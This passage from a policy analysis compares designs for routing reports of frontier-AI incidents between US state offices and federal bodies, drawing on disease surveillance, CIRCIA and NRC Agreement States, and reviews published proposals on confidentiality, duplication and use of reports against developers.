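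A state that signs an agreement with the NRC accepts reporting as one of the conditions. The NRC reviews each state's programme every few years and can suspend or end the agreement if the state falls short. This gives the commission more power over a state than CDC has over a health department. The arrangement doesn't conflict with the rule against commandeering, because a state can decline to sign or can return the work to the NRC.

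That bargain works because the NRC would regulate the materials itself if the state didn't, and many states prefer to do it themselves. No federal agency licenses AI models, and California didn't need federal permission to pass its law. A federal promise to let California regulate AI developers would therefore offer the state little today.

Congress could change that by passing national reporting rules that replace state laws except in states that sign an agreement. The Supreme Court has accepted laws that let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving regulation to a federal agency. But this design would need a federal regulator able to take over from a state that refused, and CAISSI is far from being able to do that.

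| | Disease-style arrangement | Federal reporting through equivalence clauses | CIRCIA | Agreement States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report first | Developer, to the state | Developer, to a federal body | Victim, to CISA | Company holding the licence, to the state |
| Must the state pass it on? | No | State isn't in the route | State isn't in the route | Yes, as a condition of its agreement |
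| Time before a federal office hears | Hours, if developer and state join a call | Whatever the federal standard allows; 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Up to 24 hours after the state hears of a serious event |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from state records laws; uncertain at the federal end | Uncertain unless Congress adds an exemption | Exempt by statute, with limits on use | NRC publishes short notices |
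| If the federal side withdraws | Developers still report to states; federal help stops | State duty returns only after the state revokes its designation; New York has copies | Duty remains in law, but states have no reports of their own | Companies still report to states; national database stops |
| Needed before it could work for AI | Nothing for a basic version | A federal standard | The final rule, plus a new duty on developers | A new act and a federal regulator |

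On present evidence, the disease-style arrangement is the best place to start, mainly because it can begin now and state reports would continue even if federal officials stopped responding. Its main weakness is that a cautious state official can withhold a report.

States could reduce that weakness by reversing New York's copying rule. A state law could require each developer to send a copy of its state report to a named federal office at the same time. Congress wouldn't have to order a state to do anything, and no official would have to decide whether to forward the report. But the state would lose its chance to remove sensitive details first, so the federal office's confidentiality rules would need to be settled beforehand.

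### What published proposals recommend

The best-known proposals for AI incident reporting do not appear to suggest sending reports to the federal government through the states, as disease surveillance does. Two of them came out in 2024, before any state had passed a law like California's, so going through the states was a less obvious choice.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends compulsory reports from AI companies and others responsible for AI systems, voluntary reports of incidents that the law doesn't cover, and an easy way for the public to report. It also recommends that the reports go to an independent outside body and that a separate agency investigate the most serious incidents, as happens in transport.

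Dixon and Frase want a single national framework because they expect separate state initiatives to produce uneven data. They cite healthcare, where voluntary reporting left gaps and produced records that researchers couldn't compare. Disease notification is a partial counterexample, since all 60 jurisdictions voluntarily send CDC data that largely follow shared definitions. But some states are missing from the national figures for coccidioidomycosis, which is the kind of unevenness Dixon and Frase warn about.

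*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would make reporting voluntary. Congress would set up a confidential national hub, probably at NIST, for $10 million to $25 million a year. The lower figure equals CAISI's entire current budget. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST because it works closely with companies and doesn't enforce rules against them. Their model is aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots don't have to report their own mistakes to their regulator.

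Croxton and colleagues also consider CISA, which has more experience running reporting systems, but they doubt it has the expertise for harms such as discrimination or help with biological weapons. To reward organisations that report, they would give them earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. A federal recipient could offer states the same terms.

Disease surveillance combines compulsory reporting with a trusted recipient that doesn't punish anyone. AI reporting could do the same with NIST or CAISI as the recipient, because the three state laws already make reporting compulsory.

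The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened, also recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It suggests starting with narrow criteria that the state can widen as it learns. California's law broadly follows that advice. The report deals mainly with building a system that gathers evidence and shares it with the relevant agencies, and less with the terms of an exchange between states and Washington.

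RAND's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) provides a way to compare designs, based on a literature review and a study of reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It lists seven choices that a designer has to make: the goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether near-misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. California's law covers the earlier items in much more detail than the last one.

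In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, written for the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2026) advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. That would suit a federal recipient that relied on CISA at first, but it would delay coverage of deception inside a company.

### Do three states need a system?

Three states and a few developers may not need anything modelled on a system that handles nearly three million cases a year. California's definition is so narrow that Cal OES may receive very few reports, and phone calls between officials might be enough.

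The objection is right about most of the technology. But officials can phone each other only if they know whom to call and what they may disclose, and an emergency is a bad time to settle those questions, as it was with mpox.

The volume would also grow if states widened the definition of a reportable incident. Suppose six developers each had five reportable incidents a year and filed each one with all three state offices. The offices would receive 90 filings about 30 incidents. One person could read all 90 but could easily count some incidents twice unless the filings shared an incident number. A form, an agreement and a contact list would be enough for several years, and the states could consider a database if reports reached the hundreds.

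### Duplication and delay

Routing reports through the states could also slow federal responders or get in their way. After one serious incident, a developer might hear from three state offices, two attorneys general, CISA and the FBI within a day. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House might call too, since it plans to act as a rapid-response body that assesses the causes of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

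The council could reduce the duplication by choosing a lead state for each incident, normally the one where the developer has its headquarters. The lead state would ask questions on behalf of all three states and share the answers with the other two. Until the transmission clauses change, it would need the developer's permission to share them. This arrangement wouldn't bind the attorneys general, who have their own duties and may want to investigate separately.

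Delay is easier to prevent. The agreement should explicitly allow developers to call a federal agency first, and let federal responders act before the state has classified the incident. In a fast cyberattack, the state may contribute little to the first day's response, since its main contribution is legally requiring the developer to report.

If Congress created a compulsory federal reporting system with a well-staffed office, there would be much less reason to send reports through the states first. States would do better to receive copies of the federal reports, as New York's equivalence clause provides, and keep their own reporting requirements ready in case the federal one lapsed.

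### Use against developers or state laws

Developers have good reason to worry about who will read a frank report. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Governments have also acted against developers. California is suing OpenAI, and according to CNA, the federal government barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

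Choosing a recipient without enforcement powers would help, but the recipient could still pass a report to an agency that has them. CIRCIA's limit on regulatory use would be a better model. Under such a limit, an agency couldn't regulate a developer based on information it had only from the report, but it could still act on evidence from logs, witnesses or victims. States could write this limit into their own laws, but Congress would have to impose it on federal agencies.

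Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape the consequences of serious misconduct by reporting it first. The Federal Aviation Administration takes a sensible approach, generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation through NASA's system, but not for crimes or accidents.

States, for their part, worry that the federal government could use their reports to challenge their laws. For example, Justice Department lawyers could cite three filings about one incident as proof that state rules burden interstate business. A state can lower this risk by choosing a recipient outside the Justice Department and listing the permitted uses in the agreement, although a federal statute could override those limits.

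States would have some protection here because the agreement would set terms for the reports they send to federal responders without requiring them to send any. If a report turned up in a lawsuit against California's AI law, Cal OES could stop forwarding reports that day, and developers would still have to file them in California.
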